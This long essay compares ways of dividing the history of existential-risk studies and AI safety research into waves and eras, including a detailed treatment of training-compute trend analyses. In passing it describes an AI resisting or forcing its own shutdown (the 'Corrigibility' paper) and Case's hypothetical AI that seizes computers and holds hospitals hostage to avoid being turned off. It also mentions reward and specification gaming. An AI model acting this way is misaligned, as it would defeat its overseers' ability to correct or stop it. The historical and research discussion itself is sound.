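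Beard and Torres treat neither *Superintelligence* nor deep learning as a turning point. Their chapter's epigraph is a joke from Bostrom's book about the Fields Medal in mathematics, and they cite the book again when they question whether dangerous technologies are inevitable. They don't mention deep learning. This is consistent with dividing the field by its values, because the book publicized concerns that Bostrom had held for over a decade, and a better way of training neural networks doesn't change anyone's ethics.

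Dividing the history by values, though, leaves technical alignment research with almost no history of its own. The methods that Beard and Torres list for the longtermist wave are for estimating risks and choosing between causes, and none of them helps anyone build a safer AI system. A mathematician who studied idealized agents at MIRI and a programmer who experimented on neural networks belong to the same wave if they had the same reasons for caring. The mathematician would stay in that wave even after taking up neural networks too. An engineer who worked on alignment only because unreliable products sell badly would not belong to any wave.

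### Waves that do not replace one another

Beard and Torres say that their waves are not schools of thought, that many scholars have moved between them, and that later waves have not "succeeded or replaced" earlier ones. But they also call the waves paradigms "in the sense of" Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In Kuhn's best-known account, scientists work within a paradigm until too many problems build up and a revolution replaces it with another. Beard and Torres seem to want only the looser meaning they give, "sets of concepts and practices", and the word "wave" suits that better because waves can overlap.

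Their description sometimes sounds more like Kuhn's. They define the systems wave partly by its "rejection" of tracing each risk from its main cause. In the introduction they hope that the waves offer "complementary perspectives on a common problem", but in the conclusion they call the longtermist and systems paradigms "in many ways incompatible".

Different methods in existential risk studies can complement each other. For example, one researcher can model an asteroid impact while another studies how food supplies would fail afterwards. Different values are harder to combine, because someone who thinks that future people vastly outnumber and outweigh the living will spend a limited budget differently from someone who doesn't.

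The disclaimer about individuals is well supported. Luke Kemp, a critic of the older approach, and Anders Sandberg, who had worked with Bostrom at Oxford, both co-wrote *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025). Bostrom appears in all three waves, but his place in the systems wave is doubtful. Beard and Torres include his 2019 classification of civilization's vulnerabilities there, while conceding that it "clearly retains" the older focus on hazards. They seem to have placed it there because of its date, although they placed Rees's 2003 book by its tradition.

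If no wave replaces another, each wave has a start date but no end date. The scheme can therefore be used to date longtermism's entry into the field, but not to assign a year such as 2020 to a single wave. The paper that announced the systems wave estimated that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were still longtermist effective altruists at the time.

### One approach or three waves

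Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and at Beard's centre in Cambridge, cover almost the same history but describe a single long-lasting approach instead of separate waves. Their "techno-utopian approach" rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximize the total well-being in the universe) and strong longtermism. It therefore combines the transhumanist and longtermist waves. Cremer and Kemp call it the original approach and "by far" the most influential, count *Superintelligence* among its popular books, and see "no coherent alternative". In the 2024 reprint of their paper, which directly follows the waves chapter in the same anthology, they still describe the field as "currently dominated" by this approach.

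The two accounts disagree about whether the definition of existential risk changed. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord redefined an existential risk as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They were thinking of cases like a worldwide dictatorship that eventually falls. Humanity's prospects would be much worse while the dictatorship lasted, but humanity might later recover, so its potential would not be permanently lost. Beard and Torres say this definition "differs markedly" from Bostrom's, while Cremer and Kemp call it "very similar" because it still measures a disaster by the value the future might have held.

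If values are the criterion, Cremer and Kemp have the stronger argument. The new definition changes how to treat some borderline cases, but it keeps the moral importance of a vast future. Beard and Torres also say that the "vast majority" of researchers from the transhumanist wave took up effective altruism. Their best evidence for a break is that effective altruists need not be transhumanists. Gleiberman denies even this in *Effective Altruism* and calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Shared ideas alone can't prove that claim, because it is about what the movement's leaders and funders intend.

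The field clearly grew after 2009. Beard and Torres say that effective altruism's most significant contribution was perhaps the "influx of resources", which supported existing institutes and helped to found new ones. This influx would make a good boundary, but money isn't one of their four grounds for dividing the waves.

They have a stronger case that the systems wave was new. Cremer and Kemp are right that it had little influence at first, but an approach can be new before many people adopt it. In May 2021, one of the wave's main papers, from 2018, had 24 citations, while two of Bostrom's had 1,046 between them. The comparison is unfair, as Cremer and Kemp partly admit, because Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013 and had longer to gather citations.

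### How the waves changed in retelling

The *Afterword* (Beard, 2023) to *The Era of Global Risk* gives a revised account of the waves. It lists Bayesian reasoning, the practice of assigning probabilities to beliefs and updating them on evidence, under the transhumanist wave, whereas the earlier chapter had listed it under the longtermist one. It no longer mentions effective altruism when describing the second wave, which it presents as a period of new research centres and generous funders, with "a far weaker set of assumptions" than before. Beard adds that this wave "could never have been an end in itself", which makes the systems wave sound like the natural next step.

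The *Afterword* also sets out a programme for the systems wave, to which Beard belongs. It argues that researchers should study the connected drivers of a single overall risk instead of separate risks. They should consider global injustice as well as utilitarian efficiency, and work with people from other disciplines and cultures, including people with no personal commitment to reducing global risks.

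AI safety also moves from one wave to another. The earlier chapter treated the control problem as typical of the longtermist wave. In the *Afterword*, Beard praises the volume's history of AI safety for showing a shift towards "aligning transformative AI with human society and human values", and gives AI risk as an example of the new systemic thinking. Alignment therefore falls in the systems wave when it is described as involving society.

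*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review by two of Beard's Cambridge colleagues for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, changes the scheme further. It attributes the waves to Beard and Torres but puts Bostrom in the second one, together with effective altruism. The first wave then consists of the concerned scientists, whom Beard and Torres had kept in the prehistory. The change may be a simple misreading, but it suits readers who work on disasters, because the field then begins with scientists warning about nuclear weapons rather than with transhumanists.

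Sundaram and Mani group Bostrom with the effective altruists, as Cremer and Kemp do, but not to criticise them. The division between the transhumanist and longtermist waves is therefore the weakest in the scheme. The division marked by the arrival of systems thinking is firmer, although most of the people who describe that arrival also practise systems thinking.

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) divides the field in a way that depends less on anyone's account of the past. It groups the field's publications by how similar their reference lists are and finds ten clusters, which Sundaram and Mani list. Most are topics, such as climate change, pandemics and governance. AI and transhumanism each have their own cluster. Shared references can't show what researchers value, so the clusters don't directly test the division into waves, but they fit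 the disclaimer that the waves exist side by side.

### Torres's existential moods

Torres (2024) later used a different scheme in *Human Extinction*, which covers a much longer history starting with the ancient Greeks. The first part is about "existential moods", and its chapters are named for what people believed could kill everyone. "'Till Entropy Death Do Us Part" refers to the second law of thermodynamics, which led nineteenth-century writers to imagine a frozen and lifeless Earth. "The Invention of Omnicide" refers to the nuclear age, and "Nature Wants to Kill Us" to the discovery that asteroids and volcanoes had caused mass extinctions. Torres discusses ethics separately in the second part, so the periods are no longer divided by values. The scientists who warned about nuclear war now have their own period, whereas the waves leave them in the prehistory.

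## Three eras of AI existential safety, divided by rigour

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the history of AI safety that Beard praised in the *Afterword*, is a chapter of the same book. In it, Burden and colleagues write about "AI existential safety", which means preventing harms from AI that would be morally comparable to human extinction or worse. They divide its history by how rigorously people reasoned about it, and they say in the introduction that readers will see the field "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline".

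The title also indicates the direction of the story, so readers know it before they reach any evidence. Burden was a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Beard also works. It is natural for someone at a university to think that a field matures by becoming an academic discipline.

| Era | Dates | How people reasoned | Works from outside those dates |
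|---|---|---|---|
| Early ideas | Up to 2000 | Speculation | Martin Rees, *Our Final Century* (2003); Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2006 edition) |
| Formal work | 2000 to *Superintelligence* (2014) | Decision theory and Bayesian reasoning | Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (1998); Nate Soares and colleagues, "Corrigibility" (2015) |
| Modern day | From shortly after *Superintelligence* | Experiments; scrutiny of the older arguments | None |

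The last column suggests that Burden and colleagues sort works first by kind and then by date. Like Beard and Torres, they place Rees's book before a break in their scheme, even though it was published after that break.

### How much more rigorous the second era was

Burden and colleagues call most twentieth-century thought on the subject "extremely speculative". They first quote Turing's admission in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view that machines could think, which has little to do with whether they would be dangerous. A stronger reason to call this work speculative is that Good, Vinge and the others had neither a formal framework nor any observations to support their claims. Burden and colleagues therefore treat their ideas as "nascent stirrings" of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values of a particular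 person, institution or humanity as a whole.

In the 2000s, they write, people began to use decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs. If an AI system always picks the action with the highest expected value, people can work out what it will do in situations that don't exist yet.

The clearest example in the chapter is "Corrigibility", which examines how such a system would treat its own off switch. If the system assigns too little value to being shut down, it will resist. If it assigns too much, it will force people to shut it down. If its designers balance the two so that it is indifferent, it will take large risks and then force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. This is an advance on Good's remark that the machine had better be docile. However, the paper came out in 2015, so by date it belongs to the third era.

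The other examples are less formal. Bostrom's 2003 story of a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory is a thought experiment. Burden and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint. They call Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a conjecture.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't look much worse. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", is hardly more exact.

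The evidence for a break around 2000 is better if the criterion is organization. Burden and colleagues mention new research centres, online communities and a more standard vocabulary, all of which Good lacked.

Burden and colleagues also use "rigour" to mean formal reasoning in the second era but mostly experiments in the third. A field can gain one while losing the other, and a proof about an idealized agent is in one sense more rigorous than a test of a neural network. MIRI's research on "embedded agency" develops mathematics about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It continues the second era's method, but Burden and colleagues have to include it in the third because of its date.

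### An interlude with no end

The chapter places a section called "Interlude: The deep learning revolution" between the second and third eras. The section covers the period from 2012, two years before the second era ends, to the language models of the early 2020s. It is an interlude only in the chapter's order, since deep learning continues throughout the third era.

The interlude seems to be set apart because it covers AI research, while the eras cover safety research. The distinction is useful because better AI doesn't automatically lead to better work on safety. But Burden and colleagues also say that deep learning drew in talent and funding, showed what advanced AI might look like and spurred experiments. Their division therefore leaves one of the main causes of the third era outside the eras.

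The change in method is the best-supported part of the scheme. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested whether leading algorithms in tiny artificial worlds explored safely, avoided side effects and refrained from gaming their rewards. The algorithms did very poorly. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced connections inside an image-recognition network and found groups of artificial neurons that detected curves and dogs' heads. The chapter's account of the second era includes no comparable empirical work.

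However, the works that Burden and colleagues cite for their third era suggest that the experimental era began around 2017, not in 2014. Only four of those works first appeared between 2014 and 2016, and none is an experiment on a neural network. They are a study of sudden progress in past technologies, an essay, a funder's case for supporting the field, and a piece of mathematics from MIRI.

### Scrutiny before the third era

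The third era is also distinctive because people began to question the original argument for AI risk. Burden and colleagues summarize that argument in three steps. First, sudden progress will produce a general, goal-directed superintelligence that can dominate the world. Second, almost any goal would lead it to cause a catastrophe, for instance by grabbing resources. Third, building one without great care will therefore end in disaster.

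They then discuss the critics. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that a new technology usually follows a slightly worse version of it, especially when many people are trying to build it. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might consist of many limited services rather than one general agent. Ben Garfinkel questioned whether we can learn much about the designs people will choose from what is true of most possible designs. Nobody builds aeroplanes with open windows, for example, even though most possible arrangements of the windows leave at least one open.

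Burden and colleagues conclude that the argument does not depend on sudden progress and remains at least plausible despite the other objections. In the third era, people therefore changed their arguments for the danger more than their belief in it.

Part of this criticism was much older. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, who has a section in Muehlhauser's history, debated Yudkowsky over whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would soon control the world. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

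Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that privately uses its own tools to make better ones until it can burst out and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build a rapidly improving set of computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing much. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these insights usually come from a large community. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be any different.

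Yudkowsky replied that the comparison left out something new, which was that an AI able to rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements. Natural selection had hardly changed while it produced ever more complicated animals, and people had produced ever better technology with much the same brains. Past growth rates would therefore be a poor guide to such an AI.

Hanson agreed that change could be fast, and Yudkowsky complained about Hanson's prediction of an economy that doubles every month. But Hanson doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he still thought it "quite unlikely" that an AI team could go from tiny to taking over the world within weeks.

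This covers much of the chapter's first objection, though not the objections about goals. Later critics also improved on it. The study of past technologies that Burden and colleagues cite estimated how often sudden jumps happen, which is more systematic than reasoning from the example of Engelbart. But Burden and colleagues never mention Hanson, which makes the scrutiny look newer than it was. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later dispute, handles this better by treating the 2008 debate as that dispute's "prelude".

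Hanson was not the only early critic. In October 2013 the funder Holden Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to question MIRI's plans, and brought two machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's "bad strategy".

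### Attention and money after *Superintelligence*

The case for 2014 rests mainly on what followed the book. Burden and colleagues note praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and say the publicity "may have contributed" to the later explosion in research and funding. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts, gives figures for the growth, which it dates from the book's publication.

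| Year | Estimated spending | Who was doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost entirely MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Growth at MIRI; first researchers in industry |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | More than 50 organizations with explicit programmes |

Spending roughly doubled each year. The figures are imprecise, especially for companies, where the estimate assumes $300,000 per researcher. Several researchers moved from non-profits to better-paid jobs in industry, which raised spending without necessarily producing more research. The estimates cover only projects that people in the field identified as AI safety, so they leave out related work in ordinary computer science.

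The larger problem is that the series starts in 2014. Without figures for 2012 and 2013, it can't show whether growth sped up after the book or was already under way. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 post based on a table of 323 events, covers earlier years. It lists five events, not counting grants, for 2005 to 2012 and 27 for 2013 to 2016, with the surge starting in 2015. These counts partly reflect how thoroughly the compiler searched each period. The post is also inconsistent about when its second period starts, giving 2013 in one place and 2014 in another.

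The book has a weaker claim as a source of ideas. Burden and colleagues say that it collated existing ones, and much of it had appeared before. *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already set out the orthogonality thesis and the thesis of convergent instrumental goals, and the book's contents list from Oxford University Press includes a chapter of the same name. In February 2012, Bostrom gave a talk at Claremont McKenna College (2012) called "Superintelligence: The Machine Intelligence Revolution". A month later, Muehlhauser was already borrowing terms from the unpublished book, so he had evidently seen a draft or heard about its contents.

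The chapter divides the eras by rigour. By that criterion, *Superintelligence* makes sense as the end of the second era, but it is less clear why it should begin an era of experiments. A book can open a new period without containing new ideas if periods are divided by how many people take notice instead.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Some people in the field chose a different event as the turning point. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Nate Soares, the institute's new director, wrote that "the turning point occurred in January 2015", at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. He had expected objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there was work to do. Twelve months before he wrote, fewer than five people had worked on alignment full-time.

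The Future of Life Institute, a new organization led by the physicist Max Tegmark, ran the conference from 2 to 5 January. About 80 people came, according to the institute's *2015 a year in review*. The programme in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on economics, law, how and when people might create human-level AI, and "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom and Musk spoke in the last of these, and its panel included Yudkowsky, Vinge and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. That session brought together a man whose work Burden and colleagues assign to the first era and the leading figure of the second, at a meeting that is perhaps the best candidate for the start of the third.

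Soon after the conference, by 11 January, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, including all three founders of DeepMind, had signed an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Musk gave $10 million for research grants, of which $1.5 million went to a new centre under Bostrom and $300,000 to MIRI. These grants produced much of the growth in small technical projects that AI Impacts found in 2016. The effect of the conference shows up a year late because money usually takes months to pass through a university.

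Soares wasn't a neutral witness, since he wrote the day before MIRI launched a fundraiser and credited its long-time donors with helping to bring the field to a "tipping point". No press attended the conference, and the organizers promised not to share anyone's talk without permission, so outsiders have to rely largely on attendees' impressions.

He also predicted that people would one day look back on Puerto Rico "as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment". This is a forecast of one of Danto's narrative sentences, and it has partly come true. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also calls the conference "the turning point" but cites Soares for the phrase, so it isn't independent support.

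The book and the conference are only six months apart, and the book may well have helped bring about the conference. "Shortly after" *Superintelligence* is vague enough to cover both, but they imply different criteria for dividing the history. The book brought the subject to the public. Burden and colleagues don't mention the conference, although it brought the subject to leading AI researchers, which matters more in a history of how an academic discipline formed.

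### "Concrete Problems" and the moving line

If the eras are divided by method, the best boundary is June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They listed five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or switch off its vision so that it sees no mess. It might need human advice too often to be practical, try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or carry habits from an office into a factory where they are dangerous. The paper proposed experiments for each problem, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested several of the problems the following year.

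Amodei and Steinhardt, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013, helped write the paper, as did Christiano. The paper took time to have an influence. AI Impacts estimates that at the end of 2016 DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each, while MIRI's mathematical programme was still the largest coherent project in the field.

The paper also complicates the chapter's account of growing rigour. Amodei and colleagues wrote that talk of extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective, could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Such scenarios were the second era's main subject. Burden and colleagues count that era's work as rigorous because it came after Good and Vinge, but it looked speculative to researchers who wanted to run experiments.

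The line between speculation and serious work has since moved again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with a real case each and looks for difficulties that existing frameworks don't adequately address. People seem to draw the line just before their own work. If so, a history divided by rigour will tend to put the work of the historian's colleagues in the last and most rigorous era.

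Amodei and colleagues reviewed an existing "large and diverse literature" in machine learning on safe exploration, robustness and sensitivity to risk. Burden and colleagues leave most of that literature out of their second era because its authors weren't writing about existential risk. If they had included it, safety experiments would look less like a product of the third era and more like something AI existential safety adopted from neighbouring fields.

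### How the "modern day" aged

Burden and colleagues wrote that foundation models, large models like GPT-3 that people can adapt to many tasks, were "generally not that useful for assisting with practical tasks". They cited a 2022 paper for this and called the models "merely 'stochastic parrots'". The chapter appeared in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, but doesn't mention ChatGPT. The same section includes a counterexample, OpenAI's Codex, which was already powering a commercial assistant for programmers when they wrote.

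The judgment was soon badly out of date. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first language model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network.

"Modern day" was bound to fail as a name because it identifies the era only by when the writers lived, not by what was distinctive about it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* divides the years since 2017 into four periods: institution building, a turn to working with real models, the time around ChatGPT, and consolidation from 2024. Burden and colleagues could not have known about the last period, but the first two were over when their chapter came out.

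The four research directions that Burden and colleagues called prominent have had mixed results since. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, grew from roughly 34 papers in 2020 to 657 in 2025, by the post's keyword count. Iterated amplification and debate are both ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and research of that kind lost its main institutional backer in 2024, when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. Burden and colleagues had doubted that the fourth direction, MIRI's embedded agency, would produce results in time if deep learning kept scaling, and in 2024 MIRI turned from research to communications and policy. The list did not include tests of whether real models have dangerous abilities, which attracted about $97 million in grants, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025.

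## Eras borrowed from the history of machine learning

Burden and colleagues treat deep learning as an "interlude" outside their three eras. Other writers divide the history of AI safety by changes in the technology, so that a new kind of AI starts a new era of safety work. This approach is appealing because people who worry about machines mostly worry about the kind they can picture, and because AI's milestones have exact dates.

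### Logic before 2000 and intuition after

*AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* (2024), an illustrated introduction by Nicky Case, divides the history of both AI and AI safety at 2000. Before then, AI ran on what Case calls "logic", step-by-step rules that programmers wrote and a computer followed very fast. Afterwards AI learned "intuition", Case's word for recognizing something all at once, as people recognize a cat. The distinction explains why IBM's Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no program could reliably find a cat in a picture.

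Each era has its own safety problems. A machine that runs on logic lacks common sense and carries out instructions in ways nobody wanted. Whatever its goal, it also has reason to resist shutdown and grab resources. In Case's story, an AI assigned to calculate digits of pi takes over millions of computers to work faster, then holds hospitals and power grids hostage so that nobody turns it off. A machine that runs on intuition picks up people's prejudices, fails in strange ways and works by a process that nobody can inspect. Case cites Joy Buolamwini's 2018 finding that leading face-recognition systems had an error rate of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women.

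Several of Case's examples don't fit the era they are assigned to. In the 1980s, a London medical school screened applicants with an algorithm tuned to agree with its human selectors, which took 15 points off anyone with a non-European-sounding name. Case counts this as a problem with intuition. Under logic, Case includes a program that was meant to design a clock circuit but produced an antenna that picked up signals from nearby computers. That program worked by simulated evolution, a kind of trial and error, and followed no rules about circuits. Case also puts the argument that almost any goal leads to grabbing resources in the logic era, although Omohundro published it in 2008 and Case calls it "only recently discovered". Like Burden and colleagues, Case gives kind priority over date when sorting.

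Case admits that "after 2000" is a simplification, even calling it a lie, and goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts invented the artificial neural network. A LessWrong commenter on *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* would have chosen 2012, the year of AlexNet, and thought the examples were cherry-picked. Case's more detailed timeline puts the rise of machine learning in the 2000s and the rise of deep learning in the 2010s, which suggests that 2000 and 2012 mark different developments.

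The second era's full name, "Intuition, Without Logic", was out of date within months. Case's first part came out in May 2024, and that September OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of AI's growth from the research organization Epoch AI, dates faster progress from those models. The best scores on its index of capabilities have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. Case had expected people to try to merge logic and intuition, so the scheme could easily accommodate a third era.

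### The newcomer's guide and the utility maximizer

*A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* (2022) reproduces the blogger Jacob Cannell's list of AI breakthroughs and describes AI safety as growing "in parallel". Its author, who writes as zeshen, was then taking part in Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers.

Cannell's list is also an argument, since it attributes one breakthrough after another to scaling up known methods. Its entries for 2015 include a post in which Cannell himself proposed that the brain works in much the same way. The list also wrongly records Deep Blue as crushing Garry Kasparov in 1996. Kasparov won that match and lost the rematch a year later.

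The guide uses the technology of each period to explain why safety researchers worked as they did. The pioneers started before the rise of deep learning and imagined a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a program that starts below human level and improves its own source code. Most of the research at that time came from MIRI and concerned the nature of agents and decisions. As neural networks exceeded expectations, researchers began to think that existing methods might be enough for human-level AI, and they experimented on these networks, often at OpenAI and DeepMind. Larger networks made people more curious about their inner workings, and after GPT-3 some researchers turned to training language models to be honest and harmless.

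This explains well why early work so often modelled utility maximizers, idealized agents that always take the action with the highest expected value. In the early 2000s nobody had a general AI to experiment on, and the best-known AI programs somewhat resembled utility maximizers. A chess program searches through possible moves, scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers chose, and plays the move that leads to the best score. If a much more powerful machine worked like that, the obvious danger would be a mistake in the formula, because the machine would sacrifice anything its programmers had forgotten to include.

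In deep learning, nobody writes down the finished system's goal. Training adjusts millions of connections until the network's outputs score well, and a network can score well in training while pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and the guide lists it among the topics of the deep learning years. Someone who pictured a machine whose goal was a handwritten formula had little reason to study it.

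But the technology can't be the whole explanation. Neural networks were decades old by 2000, so the pioneers could have pictured a machine that learned its goals. They also had a reason to prefer an idealized agent, since conclusions about it should hold for any system that behaves the same way, however people build it. And MIRI's programme didn't shrink soon after 2012, as it should have if the available technology had settled the method. "Corrigibility" appeared in 2015, and at the end of 2016 AI Impacts still considered MIRI's mathematical work the largest coherent project in the field. The guide warns that its paradigms overlap and that readers should take them with "a huge grain of salt".

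Dividing the history by technology also obscures the continuity of problems that people studied both before and after a break. Specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose, falls in the logic era in Case's scheme and in the deep learning era in the guide. Both placements are defensible because people noticed the problem in older programs and then ran experiments on it with newer ones. Leveson's work on system safety hardly depends on the break because it concerns whole systems, whether or not they include a neural network.

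### Fitting an era to data

Case and zeshen chose their breaks by judgment. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) measured training compute and looked for changes in its trend. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Most came from papers that reported experiments, advanced the state of the art and passed at least one test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Systems from 2020 onwards had not had time to gather citations, so the team picked those subjectively. Many papers don't report compute, so Sevilla and colleagues estimated it from the network's design or from the chips and hours it used. They expected most estimates to be right within a factor of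 about two. They left out a few systems that used far less compute than others of their time.

Compute grew by a factor of more than 10^19 over the period, so they fitted straight lines to its logarithm:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (time in years)

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, by which compute grows each year.

| Segment | Systems | Slope per year | Doubling time | 95% interval |
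|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 0.2 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular scale | 72 | 0.6 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large scale | 16 | 0.4 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Compute doubles when its base-10 logarithm rises by log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, so a slope of 0.6 a year gives a doubling time of 0.301 ÷ 0.6 = 0.50 years, or 6.0 months. The table has 5.7 months because Sevilla and colleagues used the slope before rounding. Rounding matters more for the earlier segment, where a slope of exactly 0.2 would give 18 months instead of 21. Compute grew by about half each year before 2010 and roughly quadrupled each year afterwards.

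A change that large is hard to explain by the choice of systems, but the fits don't show when it happened. When Sevilla and colleagues started the deep learning era in 2012 instead of 2010, the doubling time after the break went from 5.6 months to 5.7. They saw no sudden jump at either date.

The data in "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" support the existence of a break, but the paper dates it to 2010 on ordinary historical evidence. AlexNet, which won its contest in September 2012, was a large network trained on graphics chips that beat older techniques by a wide margin, but earlier systems had some or all of these features. Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips by 2006 and had built networks about as deep as AlexNet by 2010. Specialists in speech recognition adopted deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's win.

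The evidence for the third era is weaker. Sevilla and colleagues noticed that some systems, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, used around a hundred times more compute than the rest. They picked these systems by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They list 13 systems that could reasonably belong to either group. A lower threshold enlarges the high-compute group from 20 systems to 32 and lengthens the doubling time of its compute from 10.3 months to 11.6, a small difference given the uncertainty in both estimates.

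The large-scale era also didn't end the one before it. The compute used to train regular systems kept growing at the same rate after 2015, while a few companies with big budgets started a second trend of systems trained with more compute. In this respect the compute eras resemble Beard and Torres's waves, which have start dates but no end dates.

### How the breaks moved

Earlier analyses of the same years reached different conclusions. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI fitted one line to 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems and argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, an improved 2017 version of AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses mixed two trends, one for regular systems and one for large-scale systems.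 They concede that they are "not confident" in that distinction, and that a single trend that slowed after 2017 is also possible.

Sevilla and several of his co-authors later founded Epoch AI, which has kept expanding the dataset. By May 2024 it had 333 estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the original paper. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, close to the earlier figure. The analysis also tested whether a change in growth rate or a sudden jump after 2010 fit the data for all notable models better than a single steady trend, and neither clearly did.

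Breaks do appear when the analysis covers only the largest models, but none in 2015. Epoch had also changed its definition of frontier models from those much larger than their contemporaries to those among the ten largest when released.

| Systems included | Where a break appears |
|---|---|
| All milestone systems, 1952 to 2022 | About 2010, when growth speeds up |
| Systems far above their contemporaries | Late 2015, when a second trend begins |
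| All notable models since 2010 | No clear break |
| The ten largest models at any time | About 2018, when growth slows |
| The ten largest language models at any time | Mid-2020, when growth slows as they catch up with other AI |

None of these breaks falls at the release of ChatGPT.

The 2018 slowdown depends partly on two systems, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Epoch left them out because most of their compute went into playing practice games to generate data. With them included, growth after the slowdown is a factor of 3.3 a year instead of 4.2.

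Epoch AI's estimates have also changed. Lyzhov's comparison implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10^23 operations to train, but a later Epoch AI table gives 6.5 × 10^20, about 300 times less. The new figure may leave out the compute used for practice games. Either way, the change is far larger than the margins in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, where even a "speculative" figure should be within a factor of about 31. AlphaGo Zero had been one of the most striking members of the large-scale era, but on the new figure it no longer stands out and used less compute than AlphaGo Lee, a version from 2016.

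The meaning of "large-scale" has also changed. Epoch AI now applies it to models that took more than 10^23 operations to train. By its estimates, the first model to pass that threshold was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game *StarCraft II*, in October 2019. The first AlphaGo was below the threshold by a factor of more than 200. Applying the database's current definition to the 2022 paper's "large-scale" era would move the start of that era four years later.

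The acceleration around 2010 is therefore the only boundary based on compute that has held up well. But it is a fact about machine learning, so a historian of AI safety still has to show that it changed safety work.

### AlexNet and the lag

AlexNet's victory in 2012 is the usual date for the start of deep learning. Deep learning helped change AI safety research, but only years later, so 2012 is a poor start for a new era of that research. Amodei, Olah and colleagues published "Concrete Problems" in June 2016, almost four years after AlexNet, or closer to six years after the start of deep learning if that is dated to 2010. *AI Safety Gridworlds* followed in 2017. A boundary at 2012 would also put *Superintelligence* and "Corrigibility" in the deep learning era, although neither depends on deep learning.

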